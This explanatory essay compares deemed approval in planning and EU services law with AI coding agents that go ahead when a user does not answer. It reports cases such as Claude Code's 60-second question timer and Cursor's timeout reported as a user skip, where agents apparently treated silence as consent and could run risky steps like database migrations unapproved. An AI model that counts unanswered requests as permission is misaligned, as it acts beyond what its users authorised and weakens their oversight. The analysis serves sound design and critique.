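# When no answer counts as yes: deemed approval, silence as consent, and AI agents that proceed on timeout

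## How a rule turns silence into an answer

Deemed approval is a rule under which a request counts as granted if the person or body asked does not answer by a deadline. European lawyers usually call it tacit authorisation. Laws, contracts and organisations also attach other consequences to silence, and under many rules silence does not count as consent at all. Deemed approval has long been a subject of administrative law, and it gained a new application in 2025 and 2026, when several coding agents continued working after their users did not answer a request.

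The typical case is a permit office that misses its deadline. In England, a homeowner who wants to build a fairly large single-storey extension at the back of the house can often avoid a full planning application. Under *The Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015*, the owner sends the local planning authority, usually the council, a description of the extension, a plan of the site and the addresses of the adjoining premises. The authority then notifies the neighbours. If it does not tell the owner whether it gives or refuses approval within 42 days of receiving the information, the owner may start building, even if nobody at the authority has formed a view on the extension.

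### Six parts of the rule

Any rule that turns silence into an answer has six parts: someone who asks, someone who must answer, proof that the request arrived, a period for answering, a consequence of silence, and a way to undo that consequence.

The homeowner is the requester, who asks for the answer and will act on it. The council is the decider. The neighbours are third parties, who are affected by the extension but neither ask nor decide. English law gives them at least 21 days to object, and one objection obliges the council to consider the effect on the amenity (roughly, the pleasantness of living there) of all the adjoining premises, including those whose occupiers said nothing. But the 42-day clause makes no exception for objections, so if the council receives one and then does nothing, the homeowner may still build.

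Proof of arrival matters because the 42 days run from receipt, not from posting. The notice to the neighbours must state when the authority received the information and when the period will end, and the owner gets a copy. Councils that run similar rules for business licences tend to require a complete application. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent explained*, for example, applies the rule only to applications that are complete and include any fee due. Some rules also require the requester to state what silence will mean. *Part 5 Miscellaneous and General*, a set of UK provisions on consents that an "undertaker" needs from public authorities, deems consent given after 28 days, but every application must contain a written statement that this will happen.

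Periods vary a good deal. For ordinary planning applications in England, the authority has eight weeks, or 13 for major development (*Gluck v SSHCLG*, High Court, 2020). The applicant can agree in writing to a longer period, according to the British government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*. It matters who can change the period, because an authority that can suspend or restart it by itself, for instance by declaring an application incomplete, can keep the deadline from ever arriving. This is usually called clock-stopping.

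A rule that turns silence into approval must also settle what has been approved. An officer who grants a permit can write down what it covers, but when the officer doesn't respond, the terms have to come from the request. The English order therefore requires the owner to build according to the information submitted, unless the owner and the authority agree otherwise in writing. The general limits still apply. For example, the materials must look similar to those of the existing house, according to Planning Portal's guide for applicants, *Notification of a proposed larger Home Extension*. German law guards against vague permissions by letting an application become a tacit authorisation only if its content is sufficiently definite, according to *Silence is Golden?* (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013).

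Legislators differ on how a deemed decision can be undone. In Spain, an authority that decides late must confirm a deemed approval but can still decide either way after a deemed refusal, according to the European e-Justice Portal, the EU's public guide to national legal systems. Other systems let the authority revoke the approval or let a neighbour challenge it in court. None of these rules undoes work already done under the approval, and an extension may be largely built by the time the approval is revoked.

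### Other things silence can produce

English law treats a house extension differently depending on its size, which makes extensions a convenient example for distinguishing related rules. The house in this example is detached and outside conservation areas and other protected land.

If the extension reaches no more than four metres beyond the original rear wall, the owner generally doesn't need an answer from anyone. The owner has a standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions. Planning Portal lists porches, loft conversions and small extensions among the works it may cover, subject to set limits and conditions. The owner doesn't ask the council to permit the work, so the council's silence has no effect.

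Between four and eight metres, the 42-day rule applies, and silence produces a deemed approval.

Beyond eight metres the owner has to make an ordinary planning application, which is deemed refused if the authority misses its deadline. Under section 78 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990*, an applicant who has heard nothing within the period may appeal to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who handles the appeal as if the authority had refused. The owner may not build in the meantime. The deemed refusal exists so that the owner can appeal, and some laws let the applicant decide whether there is a refusal at all. Under *Schedule 4 Grant of Permits*, part of a UK permit regime, an application that the authority has not decided in time counts as refused only if the applicant tells the authority in writing that he treats its failure as a refusal.

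An owner who hears nothing and never appeals has neither permission nor a refusal. According to Local Government Lawyer, English authorities have no power to withdraw the application but may record it as "finally disposed of" so that it does not stay open forever. In *Return an old application*, a planning forum thread, one practitioner describes the condition for this as long inactivity with no appeal for non-determination. This comes close to plain expiry, in which a request lapses without a decision.

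In a no-objection procedure, a proposal takes effect unless someone entitled to object does so in time. This is easily mistaken for deemed approval. Suppose Parliament took the council out of the extension scheme and let the owner build unless a neighbour objected within 21 days. Silence would still let the owner build, as it does under the 42-day rule. But the council has a duty to process the notification, so something has gone wrong when it lets the period run out, whereas neighbours have no duty to reply. Most of them would stay silent, and the procedure would be working as intended.

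Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, distinguish a positive legal fiction, under which silence means approval, from a negative one, under which it means rejection. They observe that no legal system uses only one. In England, both can apply in the same back garden.

### Evidence of agreement, or an effect fixed by rule

Silence can count as a yes either because it is taken as agreement or because a rule lets the applicant proceed whether or not anyone agrees. People often confuse these two reasons, including on councils' own websites. North Tyneside Council's *Will tacit consent apply?* explains tacit consent as agreeing to something through actions or inactions, which makes it a fact about the council's attitude. West Suffolk Council's *Tacit authorisation* tells applicants that they may "act as though" their application is granted, which covers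 what they may do but leaves open what anyone at the council thinks.

On the first view, silence is evidence that the decider agrees. How good the evidence is depends on a comparison: how likely would silence be if the decider agreed, and how likely if the decider did not? In symbols, what counts is the ratio P(silence | agrees) / P(silence | disagrees). Suppose that neighbours who dislike an extension object nine times in ten, while neighbours who do not mind it never object. Silence is then ten times as likely from a contented neighbour as from an unhappy one, and an observer who started at even odds should move to ten to one. Now take an overworked planning office that leaves one application in ten undecided, whatever its merits. The ratio is one, and the missed deadline carries no information about what the office would have decided. If the office is slower with doubtful cases, which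 is not far-fetched, its silence even points towards refusal. (The numbers are invented; the dependence on the ratio is not.)

Inferring agreement from silence requires a decider who received the request, understood it, had a real chance to reply and would probably have spoken up if they disagreed. If any of these conditions is missing, the evidence weakens or disappears. Better evidence also overrides the inference. For example, a neighbour who turns out to have been in hospital for the whole 21 days has not agreed to anything.

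On the second view, a rule gives silence an effect regardless of what the decider thinks. Its purpose may be to penalise delay or to protect a requester who would otherwise wait indefinitely. De Graaf and Hoogstra describe tacit authorisation as a last resort against an idle authority when they discuss Article 13(4) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), the EU law on services. They also object that the authorisation takes effect without anyone considering the public interest that the legislature required a permit to protect.

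Most deemed approvals in administrative law make sense only on this second view, as their exceptions indicate. North Tyneside excludes the approval of food premises because the public interest requires it to process the application first. Knowsley excludes applications that could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. These exclusions suggest that silence shows nothing about whether anyone looked, since they would be hard to explain if silence were decent evidence that an officer had inspected the kitchen and found it clean.

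The law can also penalise delay without granting the request. Under Dutch law, a late authority pays the applicant a daily penalty, up to EUR 1,442 in total, and a court can order it to decide, but the permit itself stays undecided (e-Justice Portal). At EU level, *Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio and Athanasiadou, 2020) points out that the treaty remedy against an institution that fails to act does not turn its silence into a positive or negative decision. The court reviews the inaction itself. A legislature that chooses deemed approval is therefore choosing to place the risk of delay on the public and third parties, when it could have left that risk with the authority's budget.

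The two justifications also differ in who can use them. Anyone can draw an inference from evidence, well or badly, but a rule that gives silence an effect must come from someone with the power to make it, and the requester normally lacks that power. A homeowner who writes to the council "I shall take your silence as permission" has no permission on day 43 unless a law makes silence count as permission.

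### An agent that waits for an answer

An AI agent is software in which an AI model carries out a task in steps, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages, instead of only producing text for a person to use. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. (Lawyers use the same word for a human agent's client.) In the simplest case, the principal is the user who set the task, who is also the decider when the agent needs an answer.

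An agent can request approval for a specific action, such as deleting files, or ask a clarifying question about what the principal wants, such as which database to use for a new project. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models gives both examples and treats them as separate situations. Qoder, another maker of coding agents, makes the same distinction. Its users respond to an approval request by saying whether to allow the operation, and to a clarifying question by supplying the answer.

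The difference matters when nobody replies. An approval request proposes a specific action, so a rule can define what silence would approve by referring to that action, just as the 42-day rule refers to the owner's plan. "Which database?" proposes nothing to approve. If the user does not answer, a deemed-approval rule cannot supply the choice, and an agent that continues has to make it. Some questions are of both kinds. An agent that asks whether to archive or delete old customer records is asking about a preference, but the answer "delete" would also authorise something irreversible, and the software's maker may never have designed the question as a permission check.

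A timeout is the end of the period for which the agent or its software waits. The software's designer decides whether it then cancels the action, asks again, saves the work and stops, or goes ahead. The designer can also set no timeout at all. In Anthropic's toolkit, both kinds of request pause the agent until the developer's program returns a response, and the pause can last indefinitely. If the program cannot keep running that long, the developer can have it shut down and resume later from the saved session. In the sample code, anything the user types other than "y" counts as a denial, but if the user types nothing, the agent keeps waiting.

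The six parts fit this situation, though some fit loosely. The agent asks and the user must answer. The period might be a minute, compared with the council's six weeks. The only proof of arrival may be a prompt in a window that nobody is looking at, and a user who has gone to lunch is as silent as one who has read the prompt and is content. Whether the result can be undone depends on the action, since a developer can usually restore an edited file from an earlier version but cannot recall an email. Someone must also have decided what happens if the user doesn't answer. That could be the user, in a setting chosen beforehand, the company that makes the software, in a default the user may never have noticed, or the agent, reasoning in the middle of a task that no reply probably means no objection.

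An agent can treat a user's silence as evidence of approval only if it has reason to think that the user saw the request and would have objected if they didn't want it granted. Otherwise, the agent needs a rule that counts silence as approval, made by someone entitled to bind the user.

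## Coding agents that continue when nobody answers

On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.198 of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a timer for clarifying questions. If Claude asked the user a question and the user did nothing for 60 seconds, the agent continued without an answer. The release notes did not mention this. Users complained, and two days later Anthropic released version 2.1.200, in which the timer runs only if the user turns it on.

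### The sixty-second timer in Claude Code

Claude Code asks clarifying questions through a tool named AskUserQuestion. The model writes up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options, and the software shows them in a dialog. According to Anthropic, these questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code and gathers requirements before it proposes changes. Before July 2026, the dialog stayed open until the user responded.

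In *Claude Code*, the developer Alders (2026) copied the output of one of his own sessions under the new version. The screen showed that there had been no response after 60 seconds and that Claude had "continued without an answer". The agent then wrote that the user had stepped away and that it would proceed with its best judgment. It was following a message from the software that included the number of seconds, a suggestion that the user might be away from the keyboard, and an instruction to go ahead. The user's silence therefore returned the decision to the model, which had just judged the matter worth asking about, and did not count as approval of any option on the screen.

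The timer applied to clarifying questions. Anthropic's release notes on the reversal mention it only for AskUserQuestion dialogs, not for permission prompts, which ask for approval before Claude runs a command or edits a file. In principle, then, the timer didn't affect the riskier decisions. But users can allow many commands in advance, and some start Claude Code with an option that skips permission prompts altogether. For these users, a clarifying question may be the only time the agent stops. If it asks whether to migrate the production database now or test on a copy first, and the timer runs out, it could start the migration without a permission prompt.

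Alders asked Claude Code to investigate its own release history, and he warns readers that most of the timeline is Claude's work. The dates come from public records that others can check. Aleksey Nogin, a user, filed a complaint on the project's public issue tracker at 02:54 UTC on 2 July. Fifty-one minutes later, a commenter posted the name of an undocumented environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the operating system) that controlled the wait. Version 2.1.199 came out the same day with 24 entries in its release notes, none of them about the timer. The complaint eventually drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

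Anthropic's notes for 2.1.198 were otherwise detailed, listing, for example, a fix for tables whose right border wrapped in full-screen mode. The missing entry matters because people who don't know about a deadline communicate nothing by letting it pass. Claude Code's users got nothing like the written warning that the British provisions on undertakers' consents require, and they learned of the rule only after Claude Code had applied it.

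Even a user who knew about the timer could easily fail to answer before it ran out. Alders asks whether he must now take his laptop to the kitchen while he makes a sandwich, and what happens when two agents ask for input within the same minute.

Thariq, the engineer responsible for the tool, explained the change on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He had tried the timer after receiving a lot of feedback that questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs, and reactions inside the company were good. He apologised and wrote that the timer should have been opt-in and in the release notes from the start. He also wrote that he had not really intended AskUserQuestion as a safety gate when he built it, but realised it had become something like one for some users.

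The problem he described was real. One commenter in the same discussion left Claude on a job he hoped would run for hours, and came back to find that it had asked a question early on and then waited. Another valued the questions as a last defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Both were using the tool sensibly. A timer that lets the agent continue without an answer helps the first user but removes the second's protection, and the software cannot tell from silence which kind of user it has.

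The commenter who worried about prompt injection also had a workaround, which was to tell the agent beforehand that the user was going to make dinner and that it should spend the next two hours on a particular piece of work. The user gives this standing authorisation while still at the keyboard, and it covers a known task and period.

### What the opt-in version does

Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), a summary of that week's releases, does record the reversal. Question dialogs no longer continue by default, and users can opt into an idle timeout. The summary also reports that background agents that finish coding work in a separate copy of the project now upload it and open a draft pull request, a proposal that others can review before merging, "instead of stopping to ask". Here too the agent proceeds without an answer, but there is no timer, and the user can read in advance what the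 agent will do.

According to Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, the timer is set to "never" by default, but users can choose a period such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Claude Code reads the setting only from the user's personal settings file, so a shared project's settings cannot turn on the timer for everyone who works on it.

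Tsukuboshi also writes that when the time runs out, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog. Silence would then count as approval of a specific option, though possibly one the user had never looked at, whereas the July message left the choice to the model. A later bug report makes Tsukuboshi's description doubtful. It quotes the message shown to a user whose question expired, which has the same wording as in July, Claude "continued without an answer".

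*askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* (claudehowto, 2026), a Japanese troubleshooting note, compares that report with another. In the first, the user had set the timer to "never", and Claude Code's settings screen showed that value, yet the agent continued after 200 seconds. In the second, the user had chosen 60 seconds and the agent kept waiting. Neither report has a confirmed cause. In the first case, the environment variable from July was present and set to exactly 200 seconds, which suggests that the old control may still override the new one. nocode.tech also reports that Anthropic left the timer's code in the program and changed its default. If the first report is accurate, the agent can treat silence as permission to continue even when the user has checked the setting and it shows "never".

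Anthropic has since added controls that work in the opposite direction. According to its release notes, Claude Code gained a setting on 6 November 2026 that immediately refuses any tool call that would have to wait on a permission prompt, and the agent then continues with the rest of its work. This is a deemed refusal with no waiting period. It addresses the complaint about blocked jobs, at least when the remaining work doesn't depend on the refused step.

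Three days earlier, Anthropic had added an option for developers who write their own checks on an agent's actions. If such a check fails to run, the option makes the software block the action "instead of letting it run". So without the option, the action goes ahead as if the check had passed. The missing answer here comes from software rather than a person, but someone still had to decide what it would mean. That decision is easy to overlook because it only matters when a check breaks.

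### Plans that take effect unless the user objects

Other companies' coding agents give the user a limited time to respond to a plan. Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before it changes any code and approves the plan itself if the user doesn't respond before a timer runs out. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, by default waits thirty seconds after presenting its plan and then starts work. In 2025 Cognition changed Devin so that it waits for the user when it is not confident in its plan. The two rules are consistent if the thirty-second wait applies only to plans in which Devin is confident, but it is unclear whether the current version works this way.

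These designs are closer to deemed approval than Claude Code's timer was, because a plan is a specific proposal. A user who reads it knows what will happen if they don't respond, and anyone can later compare the agent's work with it, much as a council can compare an extension with the drawings. The weak point is that thirty seconds is enough to notice a plan, and perhaps to read a short one, but hardly enough to find the mistake in a long one. Making the wait depend on the agent's confidence helps only as far as the agent can recognise its own errors, because a wrong plan that it is confident in still goes ahead after the short wait.

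In OpenAI's Codex, a question can have an optional field, autoResolutionMs, that sets how many milliseconds pass before the question resolves without the user. This could let a program put a short timer on a question about naming a file and no timer on a question about deleting one. In the Hacker News discussion of Claude Code, one commenter claimed that Codex has a 60-second timeout that OpenAI refuses to let users disable, and that some customers have modified the open-source parts of Codex to remove it. This claim is consistent with the field being optional, since a program could still set it on every question.

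The idea of acting unless a human objects in time is much older than coding agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten levels of dividing work between a person and a computer. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven it does the whole job and tells the human afterwards. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later described level six as giving the human a restricted time to veto. The 1978 wording, "plenty of time", sets a condition that a design can fail to meet. A timer of thirty or sixty seconds meets it only for a user who is already watching, and for anyone else the agent is in effect working at level seven.

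Engineers who study aircraft and drones call level five management by consent, and level six management by exception. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control. Twelve participants used all three arrangements to supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The system's recommendations were always correct for some participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the others, and participants were not told which group they were in. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. The results for participants' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust were less clear-cut, because the effect of each arrangement depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice.

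This is a small experiment on a different task, and it does not show how many errors a timer adds in a coding agent. But it does test the timed veto under favourable conditions, since the participants were at their stations with only the drones to supervise, whereas a developer who has left the room can't veto anything.

An explicit yes shows that someone was there, but it is weaker evidence of informed agreement than it looks. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents in which the automation proposed actions that conflicted with the pilots' goals or with instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

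### When the software reports silence as an answer

In the Claude Code case, the model was at least told that nobody had answered. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a timeout that hid this from the model. Cursor's agent can ask multiple-choice questions, which the user can answer or skip. According to *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a post on the company's forum, the model received the same text when a question expired as when the user chose to skip it.

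A user who skips a question has seen it and chosen not to answer, which usually means the agent may decide, but a user whose question expired may never have seen it. An agent that gets the same text in both cases can't tell which happened, however well it reasons, and the post reports that agents treated the text as consent by default. This would be dangerous when the question is about deleting files or migrating a database, two examples the post gives. Users could write instructions warning the agent that an apparent skip might be a timeout, but few would know they needed to.

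Users also could not plan around the deadline. The author saw delays from about 44 seconds to about three hours, unrelated to whether the computer had gone to sleep or the user was active. In one overnight session, a set of four questions expired after about 44 seconds, but the dialog stayed on the screen, so the questions would have looked open to anyone returning to the computer even though the agent had already continued without an answer.

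In June 2026 another user asked Cursor for a way to turn the timeout off, in a thread titled *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that the latest builds should wait without a timer. By August, *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* had reported the opposite problem, an agent that seemed to have crashed. The reply explained that the agent had paused and would resume when the user answered or skipped the question. An agent that waits indefinitely has to make it obvious that it is waiting. Anthropic offers developers who build on Claude a way to notify the user by Slack, email or push notification when an approval request is pending, which makes the request more likely to reach someone.

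Cursor had a second timeout, on requests to change mode. The agent could request a switch to plan mode, in which it works out an approach before editing code. If the user did not respond in time, the software reported to the model that the user had rejected the switch.

In planning law, a deemed refusal is the cautious choice because an applicant whose request counts as refused may not build. But Cursor's agent was asking to plan before editing, which was the more cautious option. After the software refused that request on the user's behalf, the agent could still edit files and had what looked like an instruction not to plan first, although the user had said nothing about either the plan or the edits.

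The same thing can happen whenever an agent asks for permission to take a precaution. Suppose an agent is about to restructure a database and asks, "Shall I make a backup first?" If the software treats silence as no, the agent restructures the database without a backup, so the deemed refusal of the precaution works as a deemed approval of the action. The same rule would have stopped the agent if it had asked, "May I restructure the database?" To know whether a default is safe, a designer has to consider what the agent will do next after a yes and after a no. Applying one rule to every question doesn't account for this, because the model decides how to phrase the question.

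### Harnesses that never answer for the user

The timers in these products are part of the harness, the software that sends the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and decides which actions need permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make and gives a testable rule for each. The rule for approval requests is that a running harness never answers one automatically.

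Joshi lists three ways to handle a request that nobody answers, and none of them is approval after a timeout. The harness can refuse after a timeout, which avoids a stall but makes the decision for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but may stall the work. Or it can wait indefinitely and send one reminder.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Joshi marks it as tested, meaning that a test in Joshi's own harness, a private desktop application named Crewroom, passed when Joshi recorded the results. Because the rule contains the word "never", a pass shows only that none of the cases tried broke it. Joshi later checked Crewroom against the whole list, but in a mode without approval requests, so this check could not confirm the rule. Joshi wrote the rules, built the harness and scored it without a second assessor, and has not published the tests.

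Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand and saw how five of them treat an unanswered approval request. Four of those five wait indefinitely. Joshi reports this count from memory and kept no record of versions or dates, so it is weak evidence about the industry. It is consistent, though, with Claude Code's timer having been on clarifying questions and with Anthropic's developer toolkit letting an approval request wait indefinitely.

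The study also found a problem similar to Cursor's false skip. If Crewroom shuts down while an approval request is open, the closing program answers the request with "cancel", and after the restart the model treats this as a refusal by the user. Joshi records the test for this as failing. The study's remedy is a separate outcome for requests that close unanswered, which tells the model that the action did not run and that nobody refused it, so the model may ask again. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround, but leaves open whether models do this.

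Waiting without limit makes little sense if nobody is going to answer, as may happen when a schedule or a message from another program starts the work. Joshi proposes that the harness then refuse at once anything that would need permission, and tell the model that nobody is there. This is consistent with the rule against automatic answers, because the harness reports that it applied a rule for unattended work and doesn't attribute an answer to an absent person. Crewroom refused every such request at once when Joshi ran it with nobody present, but Joshi still rates the rule as reasoned rather than fully tested.

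To apply this rule, a harness has to determine whether someone is watching. Joshi decides this separately for each turn, meaning the work that a message sets off. If the harness instead marked a whole conversation as watched, a message the user sent in the morning would let a scheduled job act with the user's authority that night. The drawback of the rule is that people who automate work must decide beforehand what the agent may do, and an overnight job will leave a step undone if it runs into a request they didn't foresee.

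*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of agents for long scientific projects that places a similar limit on automatic approval. Users choose how much to authorise in advance: nothing, a named set of risk classes, or everything. Even at the most permissive setting, the system never automatically approves a permission request or the confirmation of a high-risk step. It records whether anyone is attending to a pause, so an unattended agent can stop spending money instead of waiting forever. It also saves the work before asking a question, so an answer that arrives hours later still refers to something that exists.

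## Tacit authorisation under the EU Services Directive

The EU's main rule on deemed approval is Article 13 of Directive 2006/123/EC, usually called the Services Directive. Under this rule, an applicant, unlike Claude Code's users in July 2026, should know in advance how long the authority has to answer and should soon hear what silence will mean. The European Parliament and Council adopted the directive to make it easier for businesses to offer services in other member states. The directive covers about 65 per cent of service activities, including construction, retail and tourism, according to the European Commission's *Detailed information on the implementation of Directive 2006/123/EC* (2012). Member states had until 28 December 2009 to write it into national law.

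### One application, complete and incomplete

Suppose a Belgian travel agency wants to open an office in a member state where travel agencies need an authorisation. Article 13(3) requires that state to set a reasonable period for deciding and publish it in advance. If the period is eight weeks and the agency submits all its documents on 1 March, the authority has until 26 April.

Under Article 13(5), the authority must acknowledge the application as quickly as possible. The acknowledgement must state the period, the available means of redress and, where deemed approval applies, that the authorisation will count as granted if the authority does not respond in time. Because the authority writes the acknowledgement, the agency gets proof that the request arrived, and the authority can hardly claim later that it did not know the deadline.

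If the case is complex, the authority may extend the period once, for a limited time. It must give reasons and tell the agency before 26 April how long the extension will last. A three-week extension would move the deadline to 17 May.

If the applicant has received no response when the period ends, Article 13(4) treats the authorisation as granted. The text refers to a "response" rather than a decision, which leaves some room for argument about what an authority has to send. The acknowledgement presumably isn't enough, since it has to tell the applicant what will happen if no response follows.

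Now suppose the agency forgets to include proof of insurance. The period starts only once the agency has submitted all the documentation, so it does not start on 1 March. Under Article 13(6), the authority must tell the agency as quickly as possible what is missing and how this may affect the period. If the agency supplies the document on 15 March, the eight weeks end on 10 May.

Under the Directive's wording, the period does not start while a document is missing, even if the authority never mentions the gap. An agency that opens its office on 27 April therefore has no authorisation, although nobody has told it so. The authority has breached its duty to ask for the document, but Article 13 attaches no consequence to that breach. The authority's silence therefore hurts the applicant, although the same silence would have led to authorisation if the application had been complete.

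### An exception as wide as the reason for having a licence

Member states may choose a different consequence of silence where overriding reasons relating to the public interest justify it, including a legitimate interest of third parties. According to de Graaf and Hoogstra, the Commission's original proposal was narrower, allowing different arrangements only for "certain specific activities" and only with an objective justification. Some critics wanted to delete the whole paragraph on deemed approval because of the risks to safety and public health, the legal uncertainty and the difficulty of proving that an authorisation existed. The final text kept the paragraph but removed the exception's limit to specific activities and added the interests of third parties.

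The exception also overlaps with Article 9, under which a state may require an authorisation only if an overriding reason relating to the public interest justifies it. A state could then argue that every licence it is allowed to require also qualifies for the exception, since the same reason supports both. De Graaf and Hoogstra consider this argument legitimate, provided that the legislator explains its reasons. They also report a reply by the German lawyer Markus Krajewski, who argues that Article 9 concerns whether an inspection after the business has opened would be enough, whereas Article 13(4) concerns whether deemed approval would frustrate the purpose of the licence.

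Krajewski's distinction between justifying a licence and justifying an exception to deemed approval holds up in at least some cases. Suppose a state licenses estate agents to keep out convicted fraudsters. It has good reason to check agents before they start, because by the time of a later inspection the clients' deposits would be gone. But deemed approval would let in only the fraudsters whose applications the authority failed to decide in time, whereas having no licence would let in all of them. Whether the state can tolerate this depends on how often the authority misses its deadline and how much harm one fraudster can do. A legislature that cites the public interest without considering either has not justified the exception, even if it has justified the licence.

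EU legislators can write a narrower exception, as in the provisional agreement on the defence industry described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification*. The agreement lets national law depart from tacit approval where there is a grave risk to human health or national security. Few ordinary business licences would involve such a risk.

De Graaf and Hoogstra also doubt that Article 13(4) is precise and unconditional enough to have direct effect, which would let an applicant rely on it in court even if national law did not contain it. If they are right, the travel agency's position on 27 April depends on whether and how the national legislature implemented the rule.

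### The Netherlands and Germany

The Dutch government wanted deemed approval for as many licensing systems as possible, although the Council of State, as adviser on legislation, severely criticised the idea. The first draft of the Dutch Services Act would have applied the rule only to licences that the legislature designated. Parliament reversed this, so the rule applies to every licence within the Directive's scope unless a specific Act provides otherwise.

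Germany chose the opposite default. Paragraph 42a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how deemed approval works, applies to a licence only if another law, such as a building or trade law, invokes it. It can also apply to licences outside the Directive's scope. The table shows both systems as de Graaf and Hoogstra described them in 2013.

| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Licences covered | All within the Directive's scope, unless a specific Act provides otherwise | Only those for which a specific law invokes paragraph 42a |
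| Period, if no other law sets one | Eight weeks | Three months |
| Start of the period | Receipt of the application, complete or not | Receipt of the complete documents |
| Start of the authorisation | Third day after the period ends | As soon as the period ends |
| Proof for the applicant | The authority must give notice within two weeks | The authority must confirm in writing on request |

The systems differ most when a document is missing. If the travel agency applies in the Netherlands without its proof of insurance, the eight weeks start anyway. The authority can suspend the period by asking for the document, but if it doesn't, the period ends on 26 April and the authorisation takes effect on 29 April. In Germany, even if a law invokes paragraph 42a for travel agencies, the three months don't start until the file is objectively complete.

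The Dutch legislature deliberately departed from the Directive's wording. It reasoned that if the period did not start until an application was complete, the authority would have no incentive to ask promptly for what was missing. De Graaf and Hoogstra question whether the EU's Court of Justice would accept the departure, though they do not think its consequences conflict with the Directive's aim. A good argument for the Dutch rule is that an applicant who has forgotten a document is less likely to notice than the authority, which has the file in front of it. The risk falls on the agency's customers, who may deal with a business whose insurance nobody checked. Dutch law also doesn't limit how often an authority may suspend the period, which leaves room for clock-stopping.

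German applicants face a different difficulty when they believe the period has ended but the authority believes the file is incomplete. They can go to court, but the case would take so long that in practice they can only wait. German law also lets applicants sue an authority that has failed to decide in time and obtain an order requiring it to decide, without first treating its silence as a refusal. Germany could therefore use deemed approval sparingly and still give applicants a remedy for delay.

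Both countries also had to deal with the fact that a deemed approval produces no document. The three-day delay in the Netherlands gives a refusal posted on the last day time to arrive. If the authority then fails to announce the authorisation, the applicant can request the notice, and after another two weeks the authority owes a penalty for each further day. Dutch law also supplies some of the terms an official would have written. Standard conditions that a statute or policy guideline sets for a permit apply automatically to a deemed approval, although lawyers disagree about what counts as standard.

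Even so, Dutch applicants could not always tell whether silence would count as approval. They had to know whether their licence fell within the Directive's scope, but the official list was incomplete and, in 2013, had not changed since 2009.

### How widely the rule applied

The Directive provided for a mutual evaluation of how member states had implemented it, which took place throughout 2010. The European Commission used the results to estimate the Directive's economic effect. It gave each restriction on service businesses a value of 1 if a state had kept it, 0.8 if the state had made it less strict and 0 if the state had abolished it. A restriction could count as less strict if, for example, the state had introduced tacit approval.

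This scoring is weak evidence of what happened to applicants. A member state could get credit for reducing a barrier by a fifth when it enacted deemed approval, whether or not its authorities ever missed a deadline. The Commission also could not treat regional differences separately, which matters in a federal country such as Germany, where the federal states can set their own periods. It forecast that the measures adopted by then would add 0.81 per cent to the EU's GDP, but this figure covers the implementation of the whole Directive, not just deemed approval.

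The breadth of the exceptions is more informative. Spain adopted deemed approval as its general rule in the 1990s, and Dutch politicians often cited it as the model. According to a Dutch study of 2005 that de Graaf and Hoogstra cite, Spain had made so many exceptions that an authority's silence led to a deemed refusal more often than to a deemed approval. The Dutch and German laws show how far apart two states could be while carrying out the same sentence of the Directive: one made deemed approval the default for services and the other made it unavailable until a further law provided for it. (France, which turned its own default around in 2013, has a long list of exceptions as well.)

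### Intermediate steps in energy permits

The Services Directive covers energy only marginally, and energy permits have EU rules of their own. The Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026) announced a provisional agreement, reached on 18 November 2026 between member states' ministers in the Council and the European Parliament, to speed up permits for renewable energy and electricity grids. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU deal simplifies energy permits but raises security and heritage concerns* (2026), member states can choose to count an authority's silence as approval of intermediate steps in the permit procedure. The Council and Parliament still have to endorse and formally adopt the agreement, and member states would then have 18 months to put it into national law.

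The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), its negotiating position from June 2026, would let a member state treat "the specific intermediary administrative steps" as approved if the responsible authorities do not reply by the deadline. It excludes grid connection permits, as well as environmental decisions unless national law already allows tacit approval for them. The November agreement may differ in its details, since the negotiators changed at least one other part of the text. The June position would have required projects above 10 megawatts to share benefits with local people, while The Brussels Times gives the agreed threshold as 7 megawatts.

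Under the Services Directive, a state has to point to an overriding reason to reject deemed approval for a service licence, but it can reject deemed approval for a step in an energy permit without giving any reason.

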